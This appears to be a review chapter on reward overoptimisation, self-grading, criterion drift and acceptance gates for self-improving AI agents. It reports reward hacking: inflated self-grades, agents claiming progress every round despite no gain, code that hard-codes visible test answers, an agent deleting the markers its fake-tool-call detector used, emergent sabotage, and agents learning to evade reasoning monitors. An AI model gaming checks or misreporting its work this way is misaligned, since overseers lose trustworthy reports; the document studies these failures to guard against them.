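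*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stretch where true reward strictly falls as the score rises. Ordinary noise can't explain this, because quality never falls under the regressional formula. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal variant, in which the optimised answers no longer resemble those the reward model learned from. Quality declined less with larger reward models. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

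*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse, so removing one known fault from a criterion doesn't guarantee safety. Neither study covers everything that can go wrong. Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people, and its judgments always matched its own preferences. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of manipulating the score.

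### Setting up the comparison

The curve suggests what to look for, which is a rising score on the criterion together with flat or falling results on a check that plays no part in training. A designer can set up the comparison like this:

1. Choose a check that is unlikely to share the criterion's errors, such as expert marks, a test of the complete task or a physical measurement.
2. Reserve some tasks for it before the first round, and score the starting model on both measures.
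3. After each round, apply both measures to the same new answers.
4. Hide from human graders which round an answer came from.
5. Compare gains since the start, rather than raw scores, because a harder check gives lower scores even without gaming.
6. Keep the results out of training and out of routine choices between versions, since repeated selection turns the check into another criterion.

Small samples can produce false alarms. If a model passes about half of 400 reserved tasks, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a two-point fall in one round could easily be chance. A decline that continues over several rounds is much stronger evidence.

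Sometimes the gap between the criterion and the check widens while scores on both rise, as happened with Xie and colleagues' checklist score. The gain is real but the criterion exaggerates it, and training can reasonably continue. It is more serious if the score on the check falls, because further training is probably making the model worse.

### One model as author and judge

Gaming can appear even when nobody trains the model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times each. The same model, under different instructions, scored each version out of 10 and suggested improvements. Three human annotators scored each version by the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay. The model judge gave the revised essays much higher scores than the annotators did, and its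 scores stayed high when the annotators' scores fell on the last version.

A copy of the judge that was given the essay without the earlier conversation stayed close to the human scores. The same model could therefore judge the essays reasonably well, and something about the shared conversation distorted its scores. Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier versions the author and the judge could see. The judge's scores diverged from the human ones when both saw the same number of versions, but the difference was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. On grammar and punctuation, where the standard is clearer, both sets of scores kept rising. The problem was milder with GPT-4.

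Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, went further and made the model's own grade its reward in training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news story in one sentence. Each model trained under three conditions:

- Control: the reward was the true score, and the model gave no grade.
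- Honest: the model graded its answer, but the reward was still the true score.
- Self-grade: the model's grade was the reward.

In the self-grade condition, a grade of 1 earns a reward of 1 whatever the answer. Honest grading earns at most r, the best true score the model can reach, so inflating the grade raises the reward by at least 1 − r each time. On the summaries, for example, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

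The average grade exceeded the true score by about 0.92 on summaries and by 0.20 on film reviews. Even in the honest condition, the excess on summaries was about 0.55. Part of that may come from the true score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary and can be low for a good summary in different words. The two conditions used the same grading instructions, so the difference between them is the effect of the reward. Gaming didn't always replace learning, since Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

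### Agents that report progress every round

Those experiments had a true score for comparison, but an agent working on a business or research project may have only its own account of its progress. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent a website and asked it to increase sign-ups. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up, based on features such as page size and the number of steps. The agent could not reach the simulator, and Park and Choi tested that barrier before each run.

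They compared three acceptance gates, with three runs of six rounds for each. The website began with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| What decided whether a change stayed | Changes accepted, of 6 | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Sign-ups at best | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read all the files and changes | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
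| The measured change in sign-ups | 2.7 | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, although 56% of its changes brought none. In one run, for example, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing steps and adding a clear button. It then added testimonials and other standard marketing devices, each of which sounded sensible. Sign-ups fell to 91, but the agent still reported six improvements for the run.

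The stronger model was better at deciding which changes to accept, but it still accepted 40% of the harmful ones and rejected 38% of the useful ones. Nothing it could read showed how visitors would respond. In a second task, success meant meeting five written requirements, such as including an email field and using 40 to 80 words. The same judge accepted no useless changes in this task, while relying on the agent's own report still let them through. A separate judge can therefore be enough when it can read the evidence of success.

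This pilot tested one agent in an artificial world, and a judge familiar with real customers might have an advantage that it could not use in the simulator. Park and Choi also changed a definition from their draft plan, which counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. Under the draft definition, all three gates would score 0%, because the useless changes in this task all did harm. The revised definition is more sensible, but the result needs a proper repeat.

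Even the external measurement left out part of the goal. When the agent removed email verification, sign-ups rose by 7. The judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified users, and a business owner would probably have rejected it too.

### Programs that pass the tests and fail the specification

The gap is convenient to measure in software, because designers can divide the tests into visible and hidden ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could run the visible tests, which checked each feature separately. The hidden tests combined those features as a user would. In a database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining and grouping tables separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query. The specification covered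 such combinations, and for each task a reference program passed all the tests.

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. For Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, the pass rate was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap. The gap also grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

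The most striking case was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. An agent had written a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version only looked up stored results for the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search chose this worthless version over a good intermediate answer because the criterion measured only current performance on the visible tests.

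The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, has also gamed its score, but deliberate exploits of this kind were rare in SpecBench. The agent there more often wrote features that worked alone but failed together. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it may reflect how hard it is to combine features. The distinction matters little when a designer is deciding whether to accept the program, but it matters a lot when deciding how to fix the loop.

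When one experiment added combinations to the visible tests, the database gap shrank from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent had lacked only the incentive to handle them. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it hardly changed, probably because the agents couldn't do the work. More search didn't reliably close the gap either, and the worst cases often got worse.

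### Gaming that spreads beyond the task

A model that learns to game one task may behave differently elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which fine-tuning on data with 1% cheating examples led to severe gaming in later reinforcement learning. They also cite a benchmark on which such training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) found that models that learned to game programming tasks in training also became more likely to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. One remedy was to prevent the gaming. Another was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present gaming as acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to game the tasks, but the other misconduct largely disappeared, presumably because training no longer linked gaming with breaking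 rules. Inoculation doesn't fix the criterion, so the designer still gets gamed answers.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that after common interventions, a model can still show such misconduct when the context contains particular triggers. A designer who applies one of these interventions therefore needs to test the model in situations that resemble its training as well as in ordinary conversation.

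In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer.

### Whether to grade the written reasoning

If a model can game final answers, an obvious response is to grade its reasoning as well. Checking the reasoning helped in the experiments by Mang and colleagues and by Zhang.

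The objection is that the model also writes its reasoning, and a reward changes how it writes. Xie and colleagues saw this when self-correcting phrases became more common. Park and Choi, summarising a 2025 study by Baker and others, report that optimisation can teach an agent to get past a monitor that reads only the agent's own text. The reasoning may then look sound while the faulty behaviour continues, leaving the designer with less information than before.

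Much of the dispute is about what the reasoning is for. In a proof or an explanation to a student, the steps are part of the product, so the criterion should include their quality. When an agent repairs software, its notes are mainly evidence of how it reached the result. Rewarding notes for looking good weakens that evidence, because any measure becomes less reliable when it is made a target.

In September 2026, OpenAI's practice was to hide the reasoning from automated graders. Reasoning that earns no reward can still be used as a check outside training, but hiding it prevents graders from penalising bad steps directly. Hiding it also doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that training on final answers alone often reduced how much the written reasoning influenced the answer.

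A designer who grades the steps can test whether the model is gaming the grader by having experts check a reserved sample of solutions for real errors, without seeing the grader's scores. If the grader reports fewer and fewer errors while the experts find as many as before, training has mainly made the reasoning look better.

### How well the countermeasures work

Separating the grader from the model is the most direct remedy for self-grading, and Africa and Ting's honest condition shows that it removes much of the inflation. Sometimes a fresh copy of the same model is enough, as with the judge that saw only the essay. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) recommends using a different model wherever a model has to judge. Of the 50 published agent loops Macedo classified, 22% relied mainly on a model judge, while 70% relied on fixed tests or rules.

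Separating the grader from the model doesn't give the grader information it lacks, as Park and Choi found with a stronger judge. It also doesn't stop the model from learning to game the grader. Kenton and colleagues' model did so even though its judge was entirely separate and never changed. Attacking the rubric before training, as Dai and colleagues did, can find some weaknesses, but it can't cover answers that only the trained model would write.

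A check kept out of training addresses that problem because it tests the model's current answers. It becomes less reliable with use, because a team that repeatedly keeps the version with the best hidden score also selects for luck and for the check's errors. Making hidden tests visible can improve training, as it did for the database, but the designer then needs new hidden tests.

Early stopping keeps the model near its peak quality, as it did in Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote training, but can't raise that peak. If quality stops improving well short of the target, improving it further requires a better criterion, for instance a larger reward model or one trained on more preference data.

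Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the score on the criterion but not true quality. They caution that the result may depend on the training settings.

Limiting the change in each round is more promising if people supply new labels between rounds. Suppose the model covers the total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

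R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra term, βd log k, is the predicted benefit. With β = 0.5, d = 2.7 and four stages, it comes to about 1.9, more than the gain of 1.36 in the single-stage example. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short. Using stages also does not address the regressional part of the problem.

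The benefit comes from the new labels, which train each reward model on the kinds of answers the language model has recently begun to write. Taking small steps against an unchanged reward model leads to the same decline along the same curve. There is also no distance that the model can safely move in every case. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Each team has to find the limit for its own loop by monitoring a check that is kept out of training, so a team that can use only one of these countermeasures should start with that check.

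## Keeping the criterion stable over many rounds

A check kept outside training can track the loop over many rounds only if its scores keep the same meaning. Suppose the pass rate rises from 40% in round one to 55% in round ten. The answers may have improved, the model may have learned to exploit the grader, or the grader may have become more lenient. Only the last is drift, where the same answer gets a different verdict in a later round, even if nothing exploits the criterion. If the model has learned to exploit the grader, the criterion is unchanged, so an old answer would still get its old verdict.

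A standard can get better or worse as it drifts. Without something fixed to compare it against, the people running the loop can't tell which has happened.

### Judges that change with the model

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) made the model its own judge. They argued that a frozen reward model limits how far a language model can improve. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging to produce version M1. In each later round, the current version wrote four answers to each new request and scored each answer out of 5. They then trained it on the best and worst answers to each request, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The resulting version wrote and judged the answers in the next round.

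| Version | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Length of answers, relative to M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| M2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| M3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The judge seems to have improved slightly along with the answers, but it gained more from human rankings than from self-training. A model without the judging examples agreed with people 65.1% of the time. The human rankings added 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-training added 3.0. The test had only 541 examples, too few to be confident about gains of one or two points.

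The test also used human-written answers, so it could not show whether the judge had come to favour the longer answers the model was now writing. Yuan and colleagues mention length as a possible factor in the results, and ran only three rounds.

Later work took the judge further from its human starting point. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model compare possible next steps in a solution instead of whole answers. It uses carefully selected judging examples only in the first stage of training, and after that the model supplies all the preferences.

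*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler judge, whose reward for an answer is the answer's log-probability under the current model, so the reward changes every round. Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 50% and answer B 30%. If training reaches the optimum in Huang and colleagues' sharpening formula with β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and then rescales them. The difference in reward between A and B is 0.51 in the first round, 1.02 in the second and 2.04 in the third, although the answers haven't changed. After three rounds, A is about 60 times as probable as B. If the reward were frozen at its starting values, A would be about 8 times as probable. A ranks above B in both cases, so if B is the right answer, the changing reward makes the mistake harder to reverse.

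### Teachers that change with the student

Like Wu and Raghunathan's verifier training, self-distillation uses one model as both student and teacher, and only the teacher sees a reference solution. In self-distillation, the student writes a solution, and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each point in that solution. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the teacher's probabilities are the criterion.

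An earlier version of the method kept the teacher frozen. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the teacher with the latest student after every update. They measured how the teacher changed by giving successive versions the same wrong solutions to AIME problems. The average probability the teacher gave to stopping at the end of a wrong solution fell from 90.4% at first to 41.3% after 200 updates. Where a word such as "Wait" marked the start of a reconsideration in a stored solution, the teacher's probability for that word rose from 32.8% to 77.4%.

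Because the solutions were fixed, the whole difference comes from the teacher. The change looks like an improvement, since a teacher given the reference solution shouldn't support stopping at a wrong answer. The second figure is weaker evidence, because Xie and colleagues showed in their experiment that such phrases can become more common without a matching gain in accuracy.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

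A criterion can also change without training. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or signaled that it was finished. In 18 of the 54 runs, the task was to create a better version of itself, and the model defined "better", so it wrote both the prompt and the standard for judging it.

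Stroganov measured turnover by dividing the number of distinct words that two successive prompts share by the number that appear in either. Two prompts that each have 100 distinct words and share 70 of them score 0.54. GPT-4o's median was between 0.43 and 0.55, depending on the task. GPT-5.1 mostly scored 0.85 to 0.99 once its longer runs had settled. Gemini 3 Pro mostly scored 0.19 to 0.35 on two of the three tasks because it kept inventing new personas. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt lost all the words for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty).

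Rewording a prompt may not change how the model behaves, so Stroganov also compared answers written under the old and new prompts from the self-improvement runs. The model running with the old prompt judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced each one. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop, of 9 | Drafts it rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
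|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

(Gemini 3 Pro stopped in two of its nine runs, but it was no longer available for the comparison of answers.)

GPT-4o kept replacing its vocabulary, in one run for 101 versions, with no detectable effect on its answers. GPT-5.1 reused most of its words, but its answers got worse more often than they got better. A designer who compared only the texts of two prompts or rubrics would therefore have worried about GPT-4o instead of GPT-5.1.

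The counts are small, and most of the Claude models' wins came from their first prompt, which was compared with an empty one. Of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse and two were indistinguishable. The model under test was also the judge, so the comparison shows whether the model preferred its new answers by its old standard, but is weak evidence of whether a person would prefer them.

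### Human graders who revise their standards

Replacing the model judge with people doesn't remove drift. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) describes people setting up automatic checks for a language model's outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade some outputs before they could state their criteria. Grading then led them to change or refine those criteria, an effect the paper calls criteria drift.

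Another participant gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad. Consistent grades therefore don't prove that a grader's standard is stable, because the grader may have changed their mind and still be applying the old rule.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether such changes are real revisions or reactions to the particular outputs people saw. In its study, some themes became less common in people's criteria once they were reviewing outputs, possibly because the concrete examples narrowed their attention. Language models also adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw. In a loop, each round produces different outputs, so the criteria can shift between rounds. If round five's answers are fluent but contain factual errors, graders may start to weigh accuracy more heavily, and a later round's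 lower scores will partly reflect the new weighting.

### How much outside data an anchor needs

An anchor pulls a drifting criterion back towards something outside the loop. Zenil and colleagues give a simple model of how strong the pull has to be. Let P be a fixed outside distribution, such as the verdicts of a trusted panel, and let Q(s) be the model's distribution at the start of round s. If outside data get the weight a(s) in that round, then

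Q(s + 1) = a(s) × P + (1 − a(s)) × Q(s).

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each round multiplies the remaining error, Q − P, by 1 − a(s). After t rounds, the share of the initial error that is left is

(1 − a(0)) × (1 − a(1)) × … × (1 − a(t − 1)).

The table applies this to three schedules, counting rounds from 0.

| Weight of outside data in round s | In the first round | In the 20th round | Initial error left after 20 rounds | Initial error left in the long run |
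|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 5% | 5% | 36% | None |
| 1/(s + 2) | 50% | 4.8% | 5% | None |
| 1/(s + 2)² | 25% | 0.2% | 52% | 50% |

The first result is 0.95^20. In the second schedule, the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 20/21, which cancel to leave 1/21. In the third, the product after 20 rounds is 22/42, and it stays above 1/2 however many rounds follow.

The weight can therefore shrink towards zero and still remove the whole initial error, as long as the sum of the weights grows without limit. Weights of 1/(s + 2) meet this condition, but weights of 1/(s + 2)² don't, because their sum never exceeds 0.65. Over 20 rounds, though, the 1/(s + 2) weights add up to 2.6, compared with 1.0 for the constant 5%.

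The calculation covers only the error present at the start, but a drifting judge acquires new errors. Suppose each round also pushes the criterion a distance e in the same direction. With a constant weight of 5%, the drift levels off at e/0.05, or 20e. With the weight 1/(s + 2), it keeps growing, reaching about 11e after 20 rounds and 51e after 100. A designer who expects the judge to keep changing should therefore keep the anchor's weight above some minimum, even though it can fade in the simpler model.

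When samples are small, random variation in each round's data also moves the model. In the same setting, Zenil and colleagues show that the error disappears if the sum of the weights grows without limit and the number of samples per round, multiplied by that round's weight, does too. With weights of 1/(s + 2), taking (s + 2)² samples in round s is enough.

Applying the mathematical model to a judge assumes that retraining blends old and new verdicts in exact proportion, which a neural network won't do. Outside data can also have a large weight but correct little if they only repeat what the judge already represents. The mathematical model doesn't cover anchors that supply no training data, such as proof checkers.

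### Replacing, accumulating and verifying training data

Research on synthetic data, meaning training text that models wrote, gives some evidence about which training arrangements stay stable over many rounds. The main danger is model collapse, in which generations of models that learn from one another's output progressively lose or distort information. Zenil and colleagues summarise the literature as showing that collapse and the loss of rare cases occur when each generation's output replaces the earlier data. Keeping the old data, or correcting the new data, can prevent this. The findings seem to conflict only if one treats all training on synthetic data as a single process.

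Keeping old data helps greatly because it limits how much sampling error builds up over the rounds. Suppose a loop estimates an average from N real measurements, generates N artificial ones around that estimate, and estimates again. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds fresh sampling error of the same size, and after 20 rounds the variance of the estimate is 21 times its starting value. If the loop instead averages all the batches, round k's new error has a weight of only 1/(k + 1). After 20 rounds, real measurements make up less than 5% of the data, but the variance is only 1.6 times its starting value, and it never exceeds 1.65 times that value however many rounds follow.

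Accumulation limits the new error but does not correct mistakes in the original data. A verifier can correct those, but it introduces its own mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship, generates new data from it, and retrains on the data a verifier accepts. Over many rounds, the estimate converges to what the paper calls the verifier's knowledge centre, roughly the verifier's best guess, while the influence of the original data fades.

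When the verifier's bias is small, retraining helps at first by reducing random error, but the gains later level off or reverse. When the bias is large, the estimate ends up worse than it began. If the estimate settles on the verifier's guess, its squared error equals the square of the verifier's bias. For example, if the squared error starts at 4, a verifier that is off by 1 would reduce it to 1, and one that is off by 3 would raise it to 9.

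| What happens to the data | Effect over many rounds | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| New output replaces the old data | Sampling errors build up and rare cases disappear | The original errors and all the new ones |
| New output joins the old data | Sampling errors stay limited | The original errors and some new ones |
| An outside verifier filters the output | The model moves towards the verifier | The verifier's errors |

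The practical lesson for a loop that retrains its judge is to keep the original human labels in every round's training set. However, none of the results here come from a language model's judge, which can go wrong in far more ways than a regression line.

### When a frozen criterion goes out of date

Changing criteria cause a lot of trouble, but a criterion frozen before the first round describes the model that existed then. Zenil and colleagues make this point about open-ended research, where a system may have to help design the tests of its own hypotheses, and a fixed score would confine it to a bounded task. DeepSeek had a smaller version of this problem when its proof-writing model began making mistakes that the experts' labels didn't cover.

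Yin and colleagues provide the clearest measurements. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with the same method but different schedules for updating the teacher. The starting model scored 19.5% on four sets of competition problems.

| When the latest student replaced the teacher | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 41.0% |
| Every 30 updates | 60.0% |
| Every 20 updates | 63.3% |
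| Every 10 updates | 63.5% |
| Every update | 66.0% |

Each row is a single training run, scored by its best checkpoint on the test problems themselves, so differences of two or three points mean little. The 25-point gap between the first and last rows is much too large to dismiss. By the later updates, the student had learned to reconsider its mistakes, but the frozen teacher still favoured stopping.

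It is less clear how much new ability the method created. All these runs were done with the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, turned off. With that mode on, the untrained model already scored 62.1%, so most of the gain may have come from restoring the long reasoning it could already do.

Training with a changing teacher was also less stable. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy peaked at 26.9% after 50 updates and fell to 1.5% by update 200, when the average answer was about 32,000 tokens long, close to the limit. A variant without training on shortened solutions fell from 23.3% to 1.5% by update 100 and then partly recovered. The larger model's accuracy did not collapse within 200 updates.

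These experiments don't support letting everything change, because the reference solutions stayed the same throughout and the shortened solutions entered training only if their final answers matched the key. The teacher's advice on how to get from a wrong line of reasoning to a known right answer did change. The small model collapsed even though the teacher had a fixed key, so this kind of loop also needs a stopping rule based on an outside check.

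Slowing the changes doesn't replace an anchor either. Yin and colleagues also tried a teacher that kept 70% of its old parameters at each update and took 30% from the student. This teacher lags slightly behind the student, but after 20 updates the original teacher's share is only 0.7^20, or less than 0.1%.

The sensible compromise is to freeze the criterion within a round or a block of rounds and revise it deliberately in between. This probably reduces accuracy very little, since in the schedules above, replacing the teacher every 10 updates gave nearly the same accuracy as replacing it after every update. Replacing it less often also gives someone time to inspect the new teacher before training continues.

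### Telling a revision from drift

Others can check a revision only if the designer saves every version of the criterion in full, including the judge's parameters, its instructions, the reference labels and the sampling settings. Three kinds of evidence can then show whether a change was deliberate or accidental.

The first is to grade old answers again. In the example where the pass rate rose from 40% to 55%, suppose the current grader regrades 200 answers from round one with their age hidden. If 100 now pass instead of 80, the standard has become 10 points more lenient, and only the other 5 points of the rise can come from better answers. If 28 answers changed from fail to pass and 8 from pass to fail, the net change of 20 has a standard error of about 6 (the square root of 28 + 8), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the shift.

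A saved model judge can also mark new answers by the old standard, which no person can do reliably. Its verdicts vary from one run to the next, so it should first mark the same answers twice, with nothing changed, to measure that variation. In Stroganov's study, none of the models' 631 notes on their changes and decisions to stop mentioned that an apparent improvement might be noise.

The second kind of evidence comes from fixed reference cases, whose correct verdicts trusted people settled in advance. These cases can show that the judge has become worse, which a second score alone can't do, because a score of 50% instead of 40% doesn't show which standard is right. The cases must stay out of the judge's training data. The set also needs a few new cases each round, because the test that Yuan and colleagues used shows that old answers can miss a change in how the judge treats new answers.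 The old cases should stay for comparison.

Reusing the same tests isn't enough without interpreting the results correctly. In the self-improvement runs, Grok-4 repeated questions from earlier versions 37 times, far more than any other model, but 12 of its 20 sampled changes made no reliable difference.

Finally, the team should record the reason for every change before anyone sees its effect on the scores. A useful reason includes a prediction of which scores will change. Suppose a team adds a penalty for wrong doses to a medical rubric, and 30 of its 200 reference answers contain a wrong dose. If the new rubric lowers the scores of 28 of those and 3 others, the change worked as intended. If it instead lowers the scores of those 28 and 40 answers with correct doses, something else has changed, and the team should find out what before the next round.

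A reason that makes no such prediction is of little use. In GPT-4o's explanation for adopting its 50th prompt, the change was a "remarkable evolution", although the prompt kept the same eight sections and mainly swapped adjectives and headings. Grok-4's reason for adding the words "health literacy" to a list was that this was "a genuine step forward". A written reason also lets human graders change a standard openly and re-mark earlier answers, so nobody has to give a grade they no longer believe in just to be consistent.

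## Deciding whether a new version is better than the old one

At the end of each round, an acceptance gate determines whether the next round builds on the new version or the old one. The new version's current score is only part of its value, because later rounds will build on it. In most of the experiments below, a version is the program around a language model (its tools, instructions and working methods), and the model's parameters stay fixed. The same decision arises when training a new model.

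### Proofs, scores and descendants

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest test for accepting a new version in 2003. His Gödel machine runs its current program alongside a search for proofs. It switches to new code only after proving that switching now brings more expected utility than keeping the current program and continuing to search for other rewrites. The comparison covers everything the new code would do later, including its own further rewrites. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that the machine may also replace its proof search if it can prove a benefit.

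Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Its proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the environment and the goal, so a mistake in the axioms undermines every proof that relies on it. Most changes an engineer would want to try also have no provable effect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a programming agent. The tool may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different set-up, even though adding it sounds like an obvious improvement.

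Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their system starts with one simple agent, which lets a language model run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few working children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
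3. The resulting child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the best performers then attempt another 140.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

After 80 iterations, the best version solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks used to test it, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the gain carried over to tests not used in the search. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

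The requirement for entering the archive is deliberately lenient. The best SWE-bench agent descends from two versions that scored below their parents, and a rule that required a higher score every time would have rejected both. Zhang and colleagues also ran a variant that always built on the latest working version, and it did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder. The benchmark score determines how often a version is chosen as a parent and which version is returned at the end.

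That score can be gamed. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix an underlying model that sometimes wrote out a fake tool call and fake results instead of running the tool. The agent's program put special markers in its log whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text meant it was faking a call. Versions scored from 0 to 2 and could earn the second point only if they showed no fakes.

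One version scored 1.67 through legitimate repairs, such as deleting fake calls from the text. Another reached the maximum score of 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained. A gate based on the score would have selected the second version.

The researchers hid the detector's code, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. But the candidate could still rewrite the program that produced the evidence, which was a larger weakness. A gate's measurements need to come from something the candidate can't edit.

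### A good score and poor descendants

Even an accurate score can lead developers to build on the wrong version. Suppose one change makes an agent better at repairing other people's software but leaves its own code tangled, while another barely raises the score but helps the agent read its logs. The second agent may lead to better later versions even though the first scores higher on the benchmark now.

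Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which they first posted in October 2025, judge a version by its descendants instead. (Schmidhuber is one of the authors.) They call a version together with all its descendants a clade, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley. What they would like to know is how good the best agent in a version's clade will be when the search ends. Nobody can observe that in advance, so they estimate it by pooling the test results so far:

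(tasks passed by the whole clade) / (tasks attempted by the whole clade).

Here is an invented example in which every version attempts 60 tasks.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed by the version itself | 30 (50%) | 24 (40%) |
| Tasks passed by its first child | 24 | 30 |
| Tasks passed by its second child | 21 | 33 |
| Pass rate of the whole clade | 75 of 180 (42%) | 87 of 180 (48%) |

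A has the higher benchmark score and B has the higher clade score. Both measurements are correct, but the benchmark score measures how well a version works now, while the clade score measures how well it has served as a starting point. The clade score also takes more work to obtain. A new version has no descendants, so its estimate starts as its own pass rate and changes only once the system has put work into its children.

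To choose a parent, the Huxley-Gödel machine looks at each version's clade, meaning the version and all its descendants. It randomly draws a plausible pass rate for each clade, based on the passes and failures so far, and extends the version whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible pass rates, so its version is still sometimes chosen. When the search ends, the machine selects the version to use based on each version's own results, because no more descendants will be made.

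Wang and colleagues checked how well each measure predicted the best result among a version's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's score and 0.78 for the clade score. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.63. To avoid circularity, they excluded the branch containing the best descendant from the clade score. These figures give more weight to versions with more test results. Without that weighting, the SWE-bench correlations are much closer, at 0.41 and 0.51. The two measures were also tested on different versions, because each correlation comes from the family tree grown by its own method.

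The final agents differed less than the correlations suggest. Both systems started at 40% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and the Huxley-Gödel machine reached 56.7% while the Darwin version reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing was clearer. The Huxley-Gödel machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin version used 1,231, though part of this difference came from running tests and modifications in parallel. In a longer search on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel machine raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 related tasks that the search had never used, the resulting agent solved 11 more tasks than its ancestor, a gain of 5.3 points.

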